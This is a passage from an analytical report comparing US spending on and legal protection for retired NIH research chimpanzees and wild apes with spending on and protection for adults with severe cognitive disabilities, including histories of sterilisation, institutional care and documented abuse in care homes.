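NIH halted chimpanzee breeding in 1995 and made the halt permanent in 2007. NCRR, the NIH centre then in charge, explained on its *Chimpanzee Management Program* page that it could not afford to support more breeding.

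Laboratories normally kill surplus animals. NIH asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, what to do with surplus chimpanzees, and in 1997 the council advised against killing them. *Evolving Ethics*, a history of the episode by the animal welfare charity WellBeing International, notes that many of the chimpanzees carried HIV or hepatitis and were a hazard to their keepers, so there was a safety case for killing them as well as a financial one. The council's committee thought the animals' mental complexity entitled them to more protection than other laboratory species. It also expected some of the best veterinarians and technicians to resign if killing became general policy.

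The committee had reason to expect that keeping research chimpanzees for life would be expensive. According to the National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Research* (1997), chimpanzee populations behave more like human populations than like those of other laboratory animals, because chimpanzees live long and start breeding late. A 1995 projection, which Ely quotes, put the cost of keeping the research chimpanzees until the last one died, in about 2054, at $299.9 million in 1995 dollars.

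### The CHIMP Act and the end of invasive research

In December 2000 Congress passed the Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance, and Protection Act, or CHIMP Act. It requires the health secretary to provide lifetime sanctuary care for chimpanzees that federal agencies used, bred or bought for research and no longer need. The sanctuary may not allow invasive experiments on them and may kill an animal only for that animal's own good. At first the government could recall a retired chimpanzee for research in limited circumstances, but Congress removed that power in 2007.

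The Act requires the government to pay 75% of the cost of running the sanctuary and the operator to contribute the other 25%, in cash or in kind. In 2002 NIH gave the contract to Chimp Haven, a private charity in Louisiana. NCRR expected to pay about $19 million over the first ten years, with Chimp Haven contributing about $4 million.

None of this stopped the experiments, because the Act covered only animals that researchers had finished with. In December 2010 NIH commissioned the Institute of Medicine, another advisory body, to assess whether the research it funded needed chimpanzees. A year later, the institute's committee reported that most of this research did not, because scientists had developed other models and could do some of the studies on human volunteers. It proposed allowing further use only if the knowledge was necessary for public health, there was no other way to get it,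 and the chimpanzees lived in surroundings that suited their natural behaviour. These conditions could still have allowed scientists to infect chimpanzees with a serious disease that could be studied only in them.

In 2013 NIH announced that it would retire most of its chimpanzees but keep about 50 for possible research. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered under the Endangered Species Act, as wild ones already were. Captive chimpanzees had previously been listed as threatened, a lower category that permitted biomedical research. In November 2015 NIH gave up the reserve of 50 and made all its chimpanzees eligible for retirement.

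By then there was little research left to give up. GAO found only one chimpanzee that an NIH facility had used in an invasive study since 2013, and that study ended in April 2013. NIH lists falling demand from researchers among its reasons for the decision. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much medical benefit Americans would give up to protect chimpanzees. WellBeing International describes a harder case from the 1990s, when a committee at Columbia University considered transplanting chimpanzee organs into patients who urgently needed a kidney or heart, but refused. One member thought his colleagues feared the operations would succeed and create an unsustainable demand for organs.

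Some research on NIH's chimpanzees continues. Scientists may observe them, test their behaviour and use blood or tissue taken during ordinary veterinary care. NIH checks proposed projects against its definition of noninvasive research.

### The dispute over the Alamogordo animals

Retirement went slowly. In January 2016 NIH owned or supported 561 chimpanzees, but only 179 lived at the Chimp Haven sanctuary. Another 144 were at the Alamogordo Primate Facility, which a commercial contractor ran for NIH on an air force base in New Mexico. Most of them descended from chimpanzees in the American space programme. GAO criticised the lack of a schedule and recorded that NIH then announced it would move every animal to Chimp Haven by the end of the 2023 fiscal year.

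Many of the chimpanzees were old by then, and a long journey followed by introduction to strangers can kill a frail one. In 2018 an NIH working group advised moving every animal unless the move was extremely likely to shorten its life. More than 4,000 people commented. Opponents of moving the animals cited the danger of the journey and the loss of familiar keepers and companions, while supporters said that a better life in the sanctuary justified some risk. NIH thought length of life too hard to predict, so it dropped that test and decided to exempt chimpanzees if the move would severely and irreversibly accelerate the decline of their physical and behavioural health.

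Companionship also mattered in practice. In January 2022, Michigan Public (2022) reported that Huey and Pancake had arrived at Chimp Haven. They were a male and a female in their mid-thirties who had been devoted to each other for over two decades, and their keepers had sent them from Texas together.

NIH decided that the chimpanzees still at Alamogordo should stay there permanently because each was either too fragile to travel or closely bonded to one that was. Critics replied that more than half of the residents at Chimp Haven, the sanctuary, were already taking medication, according to Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps*. Three animal welfare groups sued, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that NIH had broken the law by refusing to retire the animals to Chimp Haven.

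The chimpanzees stayed where they were for another two years. NIH called the remaining 26 "moribund", which normally means close to death. The Humane Society of the United States, one of the groups that had sued, objected that NIH had been using the word for the same animals since at least early 2021. In March 2024 NIH dropped its appeal against the ruling (Humane World Action Fund, 2024).

On 1 October 2024, 23 chimpanzees aged 34 to 62 were still at the New Mexico facility. NIH then agreed to move them, though it had not changed its view of their health. According to WebJosh's *Last N.I.H. Chimps to Move From New Mexico Facility*, officials feared that the remote site would soon run short of staff and they could no longer guarantee the animals' care. Ely takes this to mean that NIH cared more about preserving jobs than about the chimpanzees. That seems too harsh, since a site without keepers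 would be worse for the animals than a risky journey. Still, the ruling alone had not been enough to move them. They reached Louisiana in early 2025, and donors pledged more than $5.6 million for a building to house them, according to Chimp Haven's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

### What the care costs

GAO calculated NIH's daily cost per chimpanzee by dividing what NIH paid each facility by the days of care it provided. For fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the average was $41 at Chimp Haven, $47 and $49 at the two Texas facilities, and $61 at Alamogordo.

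Much of the variation depends on who else was paying. Care at Chimp Haven cost about $55 a day, but the charity covered a quarter of that. At one of the Texas centres, NIH paid $78 a day for the chimpanzees it owned and $42 for those the centre owned, because other research funds covered part of the cost of the second group. Alamogordo housed no other primates, so it could not spread its overheads across a larger colony.

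NIH takes a census of its chimpanzees after each fiscal year and publishes their numbers and cost, according to NIH's *Chimpanzee Management Program*. In later accounts of these figures, Ely gives 319 animals for 2023, and WellBeing International gives 343 for 2024, including 272 at Chimp Haven. A population with almost no births cannot grow by 24 in a year, so one count must be wrong or the two must use different definitions or dates. WellBeing International says NIH has recently spent an average of about $8 million a year on its chimpanzees.

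The table converts these figures to dollars per chimpanzee per year, without adjusting for inflation.

| Period | What the figure covers | Source | Per chimpanzee per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | NIH spending of $11.58 million on 713 animals | WellBeing International | $16,200 |
| 2013–2015 | NIH spending at Chimp Haven, the cheapest facility | GAO | $14,800 |
| 2013–2015 | NIH spending at Alamogordo, the dearest facility | GAO | $22,400 |
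| 2023 | Median facility, at $79.60 a day | Ely | $29,100 |
| 2024 | NIH spending of about $8 million on 343 animals | WellBeing International | $23,300 |
| 2025 | Federal contract only, shared among all 301 residents of Chimp Haven | Chimp Haven | $19,100 |
| 2025 | All of Chimp Haven's spending on chimpanzee care | Chimp Haven | $26,300 |

A rough check supports the $8 million. Chimp Haven's federal contract was worth $5.76 million in its 2025 accounts. If the 71 NIH chimpanzees that lived elsewhere in 2024 each cost Ely's median, they would add about $2.1 million, bringing the total to $7.8 million. The years do not match exactly, but the result supports $23,000 per animal as a reasonable working figure. Ely's median is probably too high for the whole population, because it gives each facility the same weight and most of the animals now live at Chimp Haven, where NIH pays less. Chimp Haven's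 own federal figure per animal is too low, because its residents include a former pet and others that never belonged to NIH.

NIH spending per chimpanzee rose about 44% between 2011 and 2024. Ely reports that biomedical prices rose about 3% a year over most of that time, which compounds to roughly 47%. In real terms, NIH pays about the same for each chimpanzee as in 2011, and total spending has fallen because so many have died or left the programme.

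Congress had planned for the total to fall. *Public Law 113–55* (2013) authorised $12.4 million for the chimpanzees in 2014, falling each year to $9.4 million in 2018. One of the stated aims was to reduce the overall cost to the government.

Private donors pay much of the rest, though their share is easily overstated. At Chimp Haven, the federal contract equalled 73% of spending on chimpanzee care in the 2025 accounts, close to the 75% set by the CHIMP Act. WellBeing International puts the government's share of the cost of care at only a quarter, based on the $27 million that the three largest American sanctuaries raised in 2023, which included about $6.5 million in government grants. That estimate uses money raised rather than money spent on care, and it includes two sanctuaries outside the federal system.

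Ely applied survival rates for each age and sex to the 319 animals and projected that the last would die in 2062. Caring for them until then at the median daily cost would come to about $149 million at constant prices, or $231 million if biomedical inflation continues at its long-run rate. The $149 million averages $466,000 per animal for the rest of its life. An NIH working group in 2007 had assumed $500,000 for an animal's whole lifetime.

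Ely counts 918 surviving former research chimpanzees in the United States, and NIH accepts responsibility for only about a third of them. The others have the same capacities and have had much the same lives, but NIH excludes them because they belong to other owners or live at facilities it was not funding in fiscal year 2020, its cut-off year.

### Wild apes

In late 2000 Congress also passed the Great Ape Conservation Act, which created a fund for grants to protect apes in Africa and Asia. The act authorised up to $5 million a year, but Congress has generally provided less. There are probably more than half a million great apes in the wild, so the fund provides at most $10 per ape per year. Annual spending on a retired laboratory chimpanzee is more than 2,000 times as high.

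That fund is only a small part of what the world spends on wild apes. The best overall estimate is for orangutans. In a 2022 paper in *Current Biology*, Truly Santika and colleagues calculated that governments, charities, companies and communities put about $1 billion into orangutan conservation between 2000 and 2019. If there were between 100,000 and 200,000 orangutans over that time, spending was roughly $250 to $500 per animal per year. The estimate includes private money, so the public share was smaller.

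Spending on African apes is harder to estimate. The European Union and Germany help pay for national parks across central Africa, and the countries where apes live pay their own rangers. Those budgets also protect elephants, timber and watersheds, so any share assigned to apes is a guess. American support became much less dependable in 2025, when the government dismantled USAID, which had paid for much of the American forest work in the Congo Basin.

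If all these sources together provided $200 million a year for ape habitat, that would be about $400 for each of half a million apes. This is in line with the orangutan estimate and less than a fiftieth of what NIH spends on each chimpanzee. Matching NIH's figure for every wild ape would take more than $11 billion a year. The two kinds of spending meet different needs, because a wild ape finds its own food and mainly needs people to leave it and its forest alone.

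People have not prevented steep declines in great ape populations. The western chimpanzee, one of four subspecies, declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Loggers, miners and oil palm growers cleared much of their habitat, but many orangutans also disappeared from forest that was still standing, probably because hunters and farmers protecting crops killed them. Populations recover slowly because a female ape typically has one infant every four to eight years. The live trade adds to the losses because hunters often kill a mother and other members of her group to capture one infant. *Stolen Apes*, a 2013 United Nations report, estimated the resulting loss at nearly 3,000 great apes a year.

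Mountain gorillas are the main exception to the decline, and they receive by far the most intensive care. Rangers follow many of the groups daily, and veterinarians treat injured animals in the forest. In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues found that gorilla groups in the Virunga mountains with this daily protection had grown by about 4% a year over several decades, while groups without it had shrunk slightly. Visitors help pay for this, and Rwanda charges foreign tourists $1,500 for a permit to spend an hour with a group.

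Other apes in the same forests get less attention. Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda is famous for its mountain gorillas, which conservationists have counted repeatedly since the 1990s. Its chimpanzees had their first census only in 2025, when the Uganda Wildlife Authority, with support from the Jane Goodall Institute, found 426, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

### Bans on research

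Several countries prohibit research on great apes that the United States has only stopped funding. Britain stopped licensing experiments on these apes in 1997. New Zealand followed in 1999 with a law that allows research on an ape only if it serves the interests of that animal or its species. The Netherlands, Sweden and Austria passed bans in the next decade.

A 2010 European Union directive extended the rule to all member states, with an exception. A government may provisionally authorise experiments on apes if it believes they are essential to preserve the species or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease. The European Commission then reviews the decision. The ban required little sacrifice because European laboratories had almost entirely stopped using apes by then, and the exception covers the one situation where the sacrifice might be large.

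The United States has no such statute, and bills to create one failed in several sessions of Congress. Chimpanzees there depend for protection on NIH's funding policy, which a future director could change, and on the Endangered Species Act, which requires a laboratory to get a permit before harming one.

The countries where apes live in the wild forbid people to kill or capture them, and the CITES treaty bars international commercial trade in them. Enforcement is much weaker than the law. *Stolen Apes* counted only 27 arrests over the ape trade in Africa and Asia between 2005 and 2011.

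### Apes in court

Campaigners have also asked judges to treat individual apes as legal persons. In law, unlike in moral philosophy, a person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights, including a company. Most of the cases rely on habeas corpus, the procedure courts use to decide whether someone's detention is lawful.

The best-known cases began in New York in 2013, when the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, petitioned judges to send four captive chimpanzees to sanctuaries. An appeal court refused in 2014, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot hold legal rights because they cannot bear legal duties. The group replied with a version of the species overlap argument, pointing out that infants and comatose patients cannot bear duties either. In 2017 another New York appeal court answered that these are still human beings and members of the human community. That court based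 its answer on species rather than capacity, much as most participants in the rescue experiments did.

New York's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome on procedural grounds but wrote that a chimpanzee is plainly more than a thing, and that the courts would eventually have to face the question. The court considered the question in 2022 for an elephant named Happy and rejected her petition five to two. In 2025 Michigan's Court of Appeals turned down a petition for seven chimpanzees in a private zoo.

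In Austria, campaigners used disability law to ask the courts to appoint a guardian for a chimpanzee called Hiasl, under the procedure for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. They lost at every level, and the Supreme Court ended the domestic case in 2008.

Petitioners have succeeded in Argentina. In 2014 a federal court described Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, as a subject of rights, and in 2019 she moved to a sanctuary in Florida. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived in 2017. Neither ruling established a general right for apes in Argentina.

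Apes have usually reached sanctuaries without being recognised as legal persons. Two of the New York chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, lost in court but went to a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018 after the research centre that owned them agreed to retire its whole colony. Supporters of the Alamogordo animals won because Congress had already promised the animals retirement and a judge ruled that NIH had to follow the statute. This kind of statutory protection is narrower than a right to liberty, but it includes funding.

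Spain has considered a general law for great apes for longer than any other country. In 2008 a parliamentary committee backed a resolution calling for apes to have rights to life and freedom, but no legislation followed. A national animal welfare law passed in 2023 required the government to present a great ape bill within three months after the law took effect. That deadline passed at the end of 2023, and in the summer of 2024 the responsible ministry was still consulting the public about what the bill should contain.

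## Public spending and legal protection for people with severe cognitive disabilities

NIH can calculate what it spends per retired chimpanzee, but no American agency keeps similar accounts for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Governments record what they spend on "intellectual and developmental disabilities" (IDD), a wider category that includes people with autism or cerebral palsy who may have no intellectual disability. *The State of the States in Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* (Tanis, 2025) uses this definition for every total, so the cost of severe disability has to be estimated.

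### American totals

The State of the States project at the University of Kansas has compiled all 50 states' spending on services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD) back to 1977. In fiscal year 2023, the latest with complete figures, public spending on IDD services in the US was about $105 billion, according to the KU Life Span Institute's *KU study tracks 43 years of intellectual and developmental disability funding trends*. The federal government paid $60.2 billion, the states $43 billion and local governments $1.37 billion. About $87 billion of the total went through Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, according to Open Minds' *U.S. I/DD Spending Reached $105 Billion In 2023, Driven By Medicaid Growth*.

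About $8.3 billion of the 2021 total was cash benefits to people in Medicaid's home care programmes rather than payment for care, according to the breakdown of federal spending in *United States* (Tanis, 2023).

Public spending has grown faster than personal income. In 2021 dollars, it rose from $17.66 billion in 1977 to $80.61 billion in 2021. Per $1,000 of personal income, it rose from $2.20 to $3.89 over the same period, and State of the States (2025) gives a figure of $4.66 for 2023. Part of that last increase was extra support during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it may not last.

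The best count of the people served is in *Where did People with IDD Live in 2022?*, from the University of Minnesota's Residential Information Systems Project. It estimates that 1,427,068 people with IDD were receiving long-term support on 30 June 2022, the day before fiscal year 2023 began in most states. Dividing the $105 billion among them gives about $73,000 each. People receiving this support are a minority of those who might qualify. The University of Kansas' *A Look at IDD Funding in the U.S.* (2024) puts the number of Americans with IDD at 7.57 million, though many of those are children whose needs the schools meet, or adults who manage without paid help.

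### The cost of different kinds of care

Spending averages $73,000 but varies enormously between settings. The table gives State of the States figures per person per year, not adjusted for inflation.

| Setting | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported living (the person's own choice of home, with visiting or live-in help) | $36,000 | $46,600 |
| Average for people on a Medicaid waiver (explained below) | $53,700 | $70,500 |
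| Private intermediate care facility, under 16 residents | $74,000 | $85,300 |
| Public intermediate care facility, under 16 residents | $290,000 | $358,900 |
| State-run institution, 16 or more residents | $315,000 | $395,600 |

An intermediate care facility is a licensed home that provides supervision, health care and training around the clock. A waiver is federal permission for a state to spend Medicaid money on help at home or in a small group home for someone who would otherwise qualify for such a facility.

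Estimates of waiver spending per person vary with the method. For 2021, the Residential Information Systems Project (2026) reports $51,835, while CQL, an American body that accredits disability services, found that states had projected $47,315. These figures are close enough for most purposes. The rise to $70,500 in 2023 is harder to explain, though inflation was high and states were raising care workers' pay.

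State institutions cost more than eight times as much as supported living, and ANCOR's *Economic Impact of Medicaid Home and Community-Based Services* (2026) uses this gap to argue that community care is good value. ANCOR represents the companies and charities that sell community care. The comparison exaggerates the saving because people who remain in state institutions tend to need much more help than people in supported living. Medicaid also pays for food and lodging in an institution but generally not in the community, where residents pay for them from their benefits. An institution that has lost most of its residents must still heat its buildings and staff the night shift, which raises the cost per remaining resident.

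### England

Local councils in England arrange and largely pay for social care, which is help with daily life rather than medical treatment. In recent years they have spent between £7 billion and £8 billion a year on long-term support for roughly 150,000 adults whose main need is a learning disability, the term used in England for what American clinicians call intellectual disability. That is around £50,000 a year for each person and close to a third of council spending on adult social care, although these adults are a much smaller share of the people councils support.

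The English figure covers fewer kinds of spending than the American one. It leaves out disability benefits, most housing costs and spending by the National Health Service (NHS). Because the NHS pays for all the care of some people with very complex medical needs, some of the most disabled adults are missing from the councils' accounts. In both countries, a large majority of people with milder disabilities receive no long-term support, so the average recipient is more disabled than the average person with the diagnosis.

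### An estimate for severe and profound disability

None of these totals is broken down by level of disability. The Minnesota project tabulates level only for people in large state institutions (Larson, Neidorf and colleagues, 2022, *Long-term supports and services for persons with intellectual or developmental disabilities*). For everyone else, the best evidence is a survey that state agencies run among adults who use their services, reported in National Core Indicators' *National Report 2024-25* (2026). It covers about 30,900 adults in 38 states and the District of Columbia, 82% of whom had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Within that group, 11% had severe disability, 6% had profound disability, and 17% had no level recorded.

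About 17% of adult service users have severe or profound disability if the people without a recorded level resemble the rest, and about 14% do if all of them are milder cases. Record-keeping is very uneven. Colorado classes 38% of people with a diagnosis as having severe or profound disability, while Washington State records no levels.

About 990,000 of the 2.25 million adults with IDD (44%) receive long-term support, according to the Minnesota project's figures. About 35,000 people live in facilities with 16 or more residents, which the survey barely covers, so they have to be considered separately. State of the States data imply that spending on these facilities was about $7.9 billion in 2023, or $227,000 per resident. The other 955,000 or so adults receiving support live elsewhere.

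The share of residents in large facilities who have severe or profound disability still has to be assumed; in state institutions it has historically been well over half. The cost of supporting a severely disabled adult outside large facilities also has to be assumed. The low estimate uses the waiver average of $70,500, which treats severity as making no difference to cost. The high estimate uses $140,000, about the average for intermediate care facilities of all sizes in the Residential Information Systems Project's *ICF/IID expenditures in FY 2019*. The working estimate is one and a half times the waiver average.

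| | Low | Working | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely or profoundly disabled adults outside large facilities | 133,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Cost of each | $70,500 | $106,000 | $140,000 |
| Share of residents in large facilities | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Number of those residents, at $227,000 each | 17,000 | 21,000 | 26,000 |
| **Total spending** | **$13.3 billion** | **$21.7 billion** | **$28.3 billion** |
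| **Average per adult** | **$88,000** | **$120,000** | **$152,000** |

The United States probably spends about $120,000 a year on each severely or profoundly disabled adult who receives services, and about a fifth of its IDD budget on the whole group. The number of people is more certain than the cost. Applying the Swedish rate of one person in 1,060 to some 260 million American adults gives about 245,000 with severe or profound disability, so the 181,000 who receive services would be about three quarters of the total. Most of the rest may plausibly live with relatives and get little or no public help, or appear in nursing home records. The cost per person could easily be wrong by a third, because it depends on a guess about how steeply cost rises with need. These figures exclude children, special schooling and most ordinary medical care.

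### Institutions and compulsory sterilisation

The present arrangements are recent. American institutions for people with IDD began in the 1800s as places of education, according to CQL's short history of the service system. By the early twentieth century, most had become places to keep people for life. Doctors told parents to send their disabled children to these institutions, and most of the children never left.

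Legislators also set out to stop disabled people from having children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Supporters defended the law partly on financial grounds, arguing that a sterilised woman could leave the institution and earn her own living instead of staying at public expense. States sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under these laws. Many of them, including Carrie Buck, the woman in the case, probably had no intellectual disability. Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law, and from 1939 to the end of the war the Nazi state murdered at least 200,000 disabled patients.

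The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. In 2022 the National Women's Law Center, an American campaign group, counted 31 states whose laws still allowed the sterilisation of some disabled people without their consent. Judges now demand far more evidence before they approve such sterilisations, which are rare.

### From institutions to community services

In 1967, almost 200,000 people lived in large state institutions for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD), 29.1% of all American adults with IDD by the Minnesota project's estimate. By 2021, the share had fallen to 0.7%. Funding and litigation both contributed to the decline, though for a while they had opposing effects.

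In 1971 Congress let Medicaid pay for institutions that met federal standards. States took the money and improved the buildings, and federal spending on these facilities rose from $3.14 billion in 1977 to a peak of over $11 billion, in 2021 dollars. Meanwhile, lawyers sued states over conditions inside. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that residents of an Alabama institution had a constitutional right to treatment that gave them a realistic chance of a fuller life. That year, television viewers saw naked and neglected children on the wards of Willowbrook, a New York institution with more than 5,000 residents, and the children's parents sued.

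In 1981 Congress changed the financial incentive by creating the Medicaid waiver. Until then, a family that needed Medicaid's help with long-term care generally had to send its relative to an institution. Federal spending on IDD waivers rose from nothing to $30.6 billion by 2021, while spending on intermediate care facilities fell back to $6.7 billion. Institutions' share of public IDD spending fell from 75 percent in 1977 to less than 8 percent in 2023.

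Closing institutions did not reduce total spending, even though they cost much more per person than care in the community. Waivers reached people who had been living with their families at little public expense. The number of people receiving services in a family home grew from 325,650 in 1998 to 876,058 in 2020. This increase is hard to explain as a way of saving money, and suggests that voters and legislators were willing to pay for help that families wanted.

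Courts then gave the policy a legal basis. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), two women with intellectual disabilities and mental illness sued Georgia for keeping them in a psychiatric hospital after the staff treating them had concluded that they could live in the community. The Supreme Court held that needlessly segregating people with disabilities in institutions is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. A state must offer a community placement if its own professionals consider one suitable, the person does not object, and the state can reasonably provide it given its resources and its duties to other disabled people. The right therefore depends partly on the state's budget, and the Court indicated that a state could defend itself by showing that its waiting list moves at a reasonable pace.

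Some people still go from one closed setting to another. In 2023, 19% of people admitted to large state facilities came from jail or prison, and 16% of those who left went to jail or prison.

### The UN convention and legal capacity

The law counts people with severe cognitive disabilities as legal persons without requiring the proof of capacity that the apes' lawyers tried to give in court. Killing or injuring them is the same crime as killing or injuring anyone else. The remaining legal disputes are mostly about who makes decisions for them.

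The United Nations adopted its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and nearly every country has since joined. It recognises disabled people's equal right to live in the community, to receive health care of the same standard as others and to keep their fertility. It also says that they have legal capacity on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life". The committee that monitors the treaty concluded in 2014 that countries must therefore abolish guardianship and help disabled people to make their own decisions. Few governments accept this reading. It seems hard to apply to a man who does not understand that he has a choice, and critics argue that his helpers would in effect decide for him, with less supervision than a guardian would have.

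The United States signed the convention in 2009, but a Senate vote in 2012 fell five votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to ratify it. American courts still appoint guardians. In the National Core Indicators survey, 28% of adult service users had a full guardian, who can make all major decisions for them. Another 10% had a guardian with limited powers, and 11% had one whose powers the records did not specify. The law on paper only weakly predicts how well people are protected in practice. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, closed its large institutions sooner than many countries in central and eastern Europe that have.

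### The 2025 Medicaid law

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. Most of the savings come from new work requirements for adults without disabilities and from limits on the hospital taxes that states use to fund their share of Medicaid. The law does not cut disability services directly, and people with IDD are generally exempt from the work requirements.

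The risk to them is indirect. Federal law requires states to cover hospital care and nursing homes, but waivers are optional, so a state short of money can freeze enrolment or lower the rates it pays. Shea Tanis, who directs the State of the States project, fears that states will cut optional home care and rely more on institutions. Many states reduced or froze home care in the recession after 2008. The 2025 law also lets states create a new type of waiver from 2028 for people who don't need an institutional level of care, though most people with severe disabilities would not fit that group.

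Nobody can yet measure the effect, because the work requirements do not become mandatory everywhere until January 2027 and the main limits on state taxes begin in fiscal year 2028. Spending data also appear about two years late. A draft federal budget in April 2025 would have ended funding for the project that collects the data, and the project's funding is now secure only until the end of 2026.

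### Waiting lists and unpaid families

More than 552,000 Americans with IDD were on waiting lists for Medicaid home care in 2024, according to ANCOR, citing the health research organisation KFF. Some wait for years. The figure probably overstates unmet need, because several large states let people join without checking whether they qualify, and some parents sign up young children in case they need help as adults. But it excludes people in states that keep no list. Most of those waiting already receive other Medicaid services, such as medical treatment or some personal care.

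Families provide most of the care. Of the 1.43 million people receiving long-term support in 2022, 892,393 lived with relatives. Tanis estimates that there were 5.46 million caregiving families in 2021 and that state intellectual and developmental disability agencies supported only 10% of them. About a quarter of the caregivers were 60 or older, and many parents wonder who will look after their son or daughter when they die. Most of this care is unpaid and appears in no government account, so public spending understates how much people do for disabled relatives. It may also overstate how much strangers are prepared to do, since the system would cost far more if parents stopped providing care.

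### Health care and early death

The English deaths described earlier, at a median age of 57.9 and often avoidable, continue a long-standing pattern. A confidential inquiry for the English health department, published in 2013, examined 247 deaths of people with learning disabilities in south-west England. Men had died 13 years earlier than men in the general population, and women 20 years earlier than women in the general population. The reviewers judged that better health care could have prevented 37% of the deaths, compared with 13% in the general population. They found that doctors had often missed or delayed diagnoses, and staff did not adjust their routines for patients who could not describe a symptom or tolerate a scan.

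Such failures can happen without hostility. A doctor who wishes a disabled woman well may still miss her bowel obstruction by attributing her distress to her disability. But some decisions show that people value the patient's life less. In Indiana in 1982, the parents of a newborn with Down syndrome refused routine surgery that would have let him eat, the courts upheld their decision, and he died within a week. Congress responded in 1984 by making it a form of neglect to withhold medically indicated treatment from disabled infants, with a few exceptions, such as treatment that would merely prolong dying.

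The attitudes behind such decisions persist. When Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 American doctors for a 2021 paper in *Health Affairs*, 82% thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people, and only 41% were very confident that they could give them equally good care. The survey asked about disability in general, and a belief about quality of life need not affect treatment, though it can more easily do so when care is rationed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some American states had plans that gave people with severe intellectual disability lower priority for ventilators, until disability groups complained and federal officials intervened. In England, inspectors found that doctors had placed do-not-resuscitate orders on some patients with learning disabilities without consulting them or their families.

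Public Health England calculated that the COVID-19 death rate among people with learning disabilities in spring 2020 was at least four times the general rate, after adjusting for age and sex. *Long-Term Supports and Services for Persons with Intellectual or Developmental Disabilities* (Larson, Neidorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the death rate among Americans with these disabilities also rose, particularly in institutions. Underlying illness and shared housing explain part of the excess. But shared housing is itself a result of policy, and people with learning disabilities in England had to campaign before the government gave vaccine priority to everyone on doctors' learning disability registers.

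### Abuse in expensive places

High spending does not guarantee decent treatment. In 2011 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol, slapping, taunting and pinning down patients with learning disabilities. The NHS and local councils were paying an average of about £3,500 a week for each patient. Eleven staff were convicted, and six went to prison. The government promised to move everyone who did not need to be in such a hospital into the community by June 2014. More than a decade after that deadline, about 2,000 people with learning disabilities or autism are still in mental health hospitals.

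Abuse also happens outside hospitals. In 2018 the American broadcaster NPR obtained unpublished Justice Department figures showing that people with intellectual disabilities were sexually assaulted at seven times the rate of people without disabilities. The figures came from a household survey, so they excluded people in institutions, who may be at greater risk. Many people with profound disability could not have answered the questions.

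*Dehumanizing the Cognitively Disabled* (Schwitzgebel and Green, 2023) examines what abusers think of the people they abuse, which counts of victims do not show. It draws on the testimony of Amelie Green (a pseudonym), the daughter of live-in workers at a small care home for severely disabled adults. Green saw abuse there throughout her childhood and concluded that most of the caregivers she observed took part, to different degrees. In one incident, a caregiver tipped a crying woman upside down in her wheelchair and pushed a shoe into her mouth. Others kicked residents, tied them to their beds, or gave them psychiatric drugs meant for someone else. Inspectors usually announced their visits weeks or months ahead, and few residents could have told them about the abuse.

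Schwitzgebel and Green consider four motives a caregiver might have for hurting residents. She might do it for convenience, because fear keeps them quiet. She might do it out of sadism, enjoying control over someone helpless when she has little control over her own life. She might be retaliating against what feels like defiance, having forgotten that the resident does not understand the rules. Or she might be dehumanising them, in the sense used by the philosopher David Livingstone Smith. He argues that people who dehumanise others see them as human and subhuman at once, find the contradiction disturbing, and may degrade their victims to resolve it.

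Each of these motives would lead to different conduct. Staff who abused residents for convenience would use abuse that worked and stop when it didn't. Those who were retaliating would mainly target residents who sometimes follow the rules, while those who dehumanised residents would mainly target the ones who look or act least like other adults. Convenience cannot explain everything Green saw, because some of the cruelty made extra work for staff. They gave a diabetic man sugary drinks to harm him and falsely told another man that his mother had died. Before every meal, they rearranged the furniture so that residents would eat at a makeshift table instead of the good one, and they washed the residents' plates with separate sponges.

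The staff's language suggests that they dehumanised the residents. They called residents animals, whistled for them as if they were dogs, and referred to them as "it", sometimes in front of visiting relatives. Most were not native English speakers, but they used "he" and "she" correctly for other people. Yet they agreed, though uneasily, when someone reminded them that the residents were people with rights.

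This is one person's account of one small care home, so it cannot show how common such abuse is. It also does not settle which motive came first. A caregiver who already hits residents because she is exhausted has a reason to start calling them animals, and Schwitzgebel and Green accept that the motives can reinforce each other. They describe the caregivers as ordinary people who had chosen a helping profession and did their clients considerable good overall, which makes the conditions of the job a more likely cause than unusual malice.

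The account complicates the rescue experiments, in which most participants put a severely impaired human before an equally capable chimpanzee. Those participants read a few lines about an imaginary patient, while the caregivers Green describes lived with real patients, unsupervised and for low pay. These caregivers knew that the residents were human, but that did not reliably protect the residents. Schwitzgebel and Green propose a broader idea of being human that does not treat high intelligence as essential. They suspect that it would reduce abuse but offer no test, and unannounced inspections would be easier to try.

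## How far spending measures moral concern

The United States spends roughly $120,000 a year on each severely or profoundly disabled adult who receives services, and about $23,000 on each retired NIH chimpanzee. The first figure is about five times the second, but using that ratio to measure how much more Americans care about the human requires several choices, each of which can change the answer.

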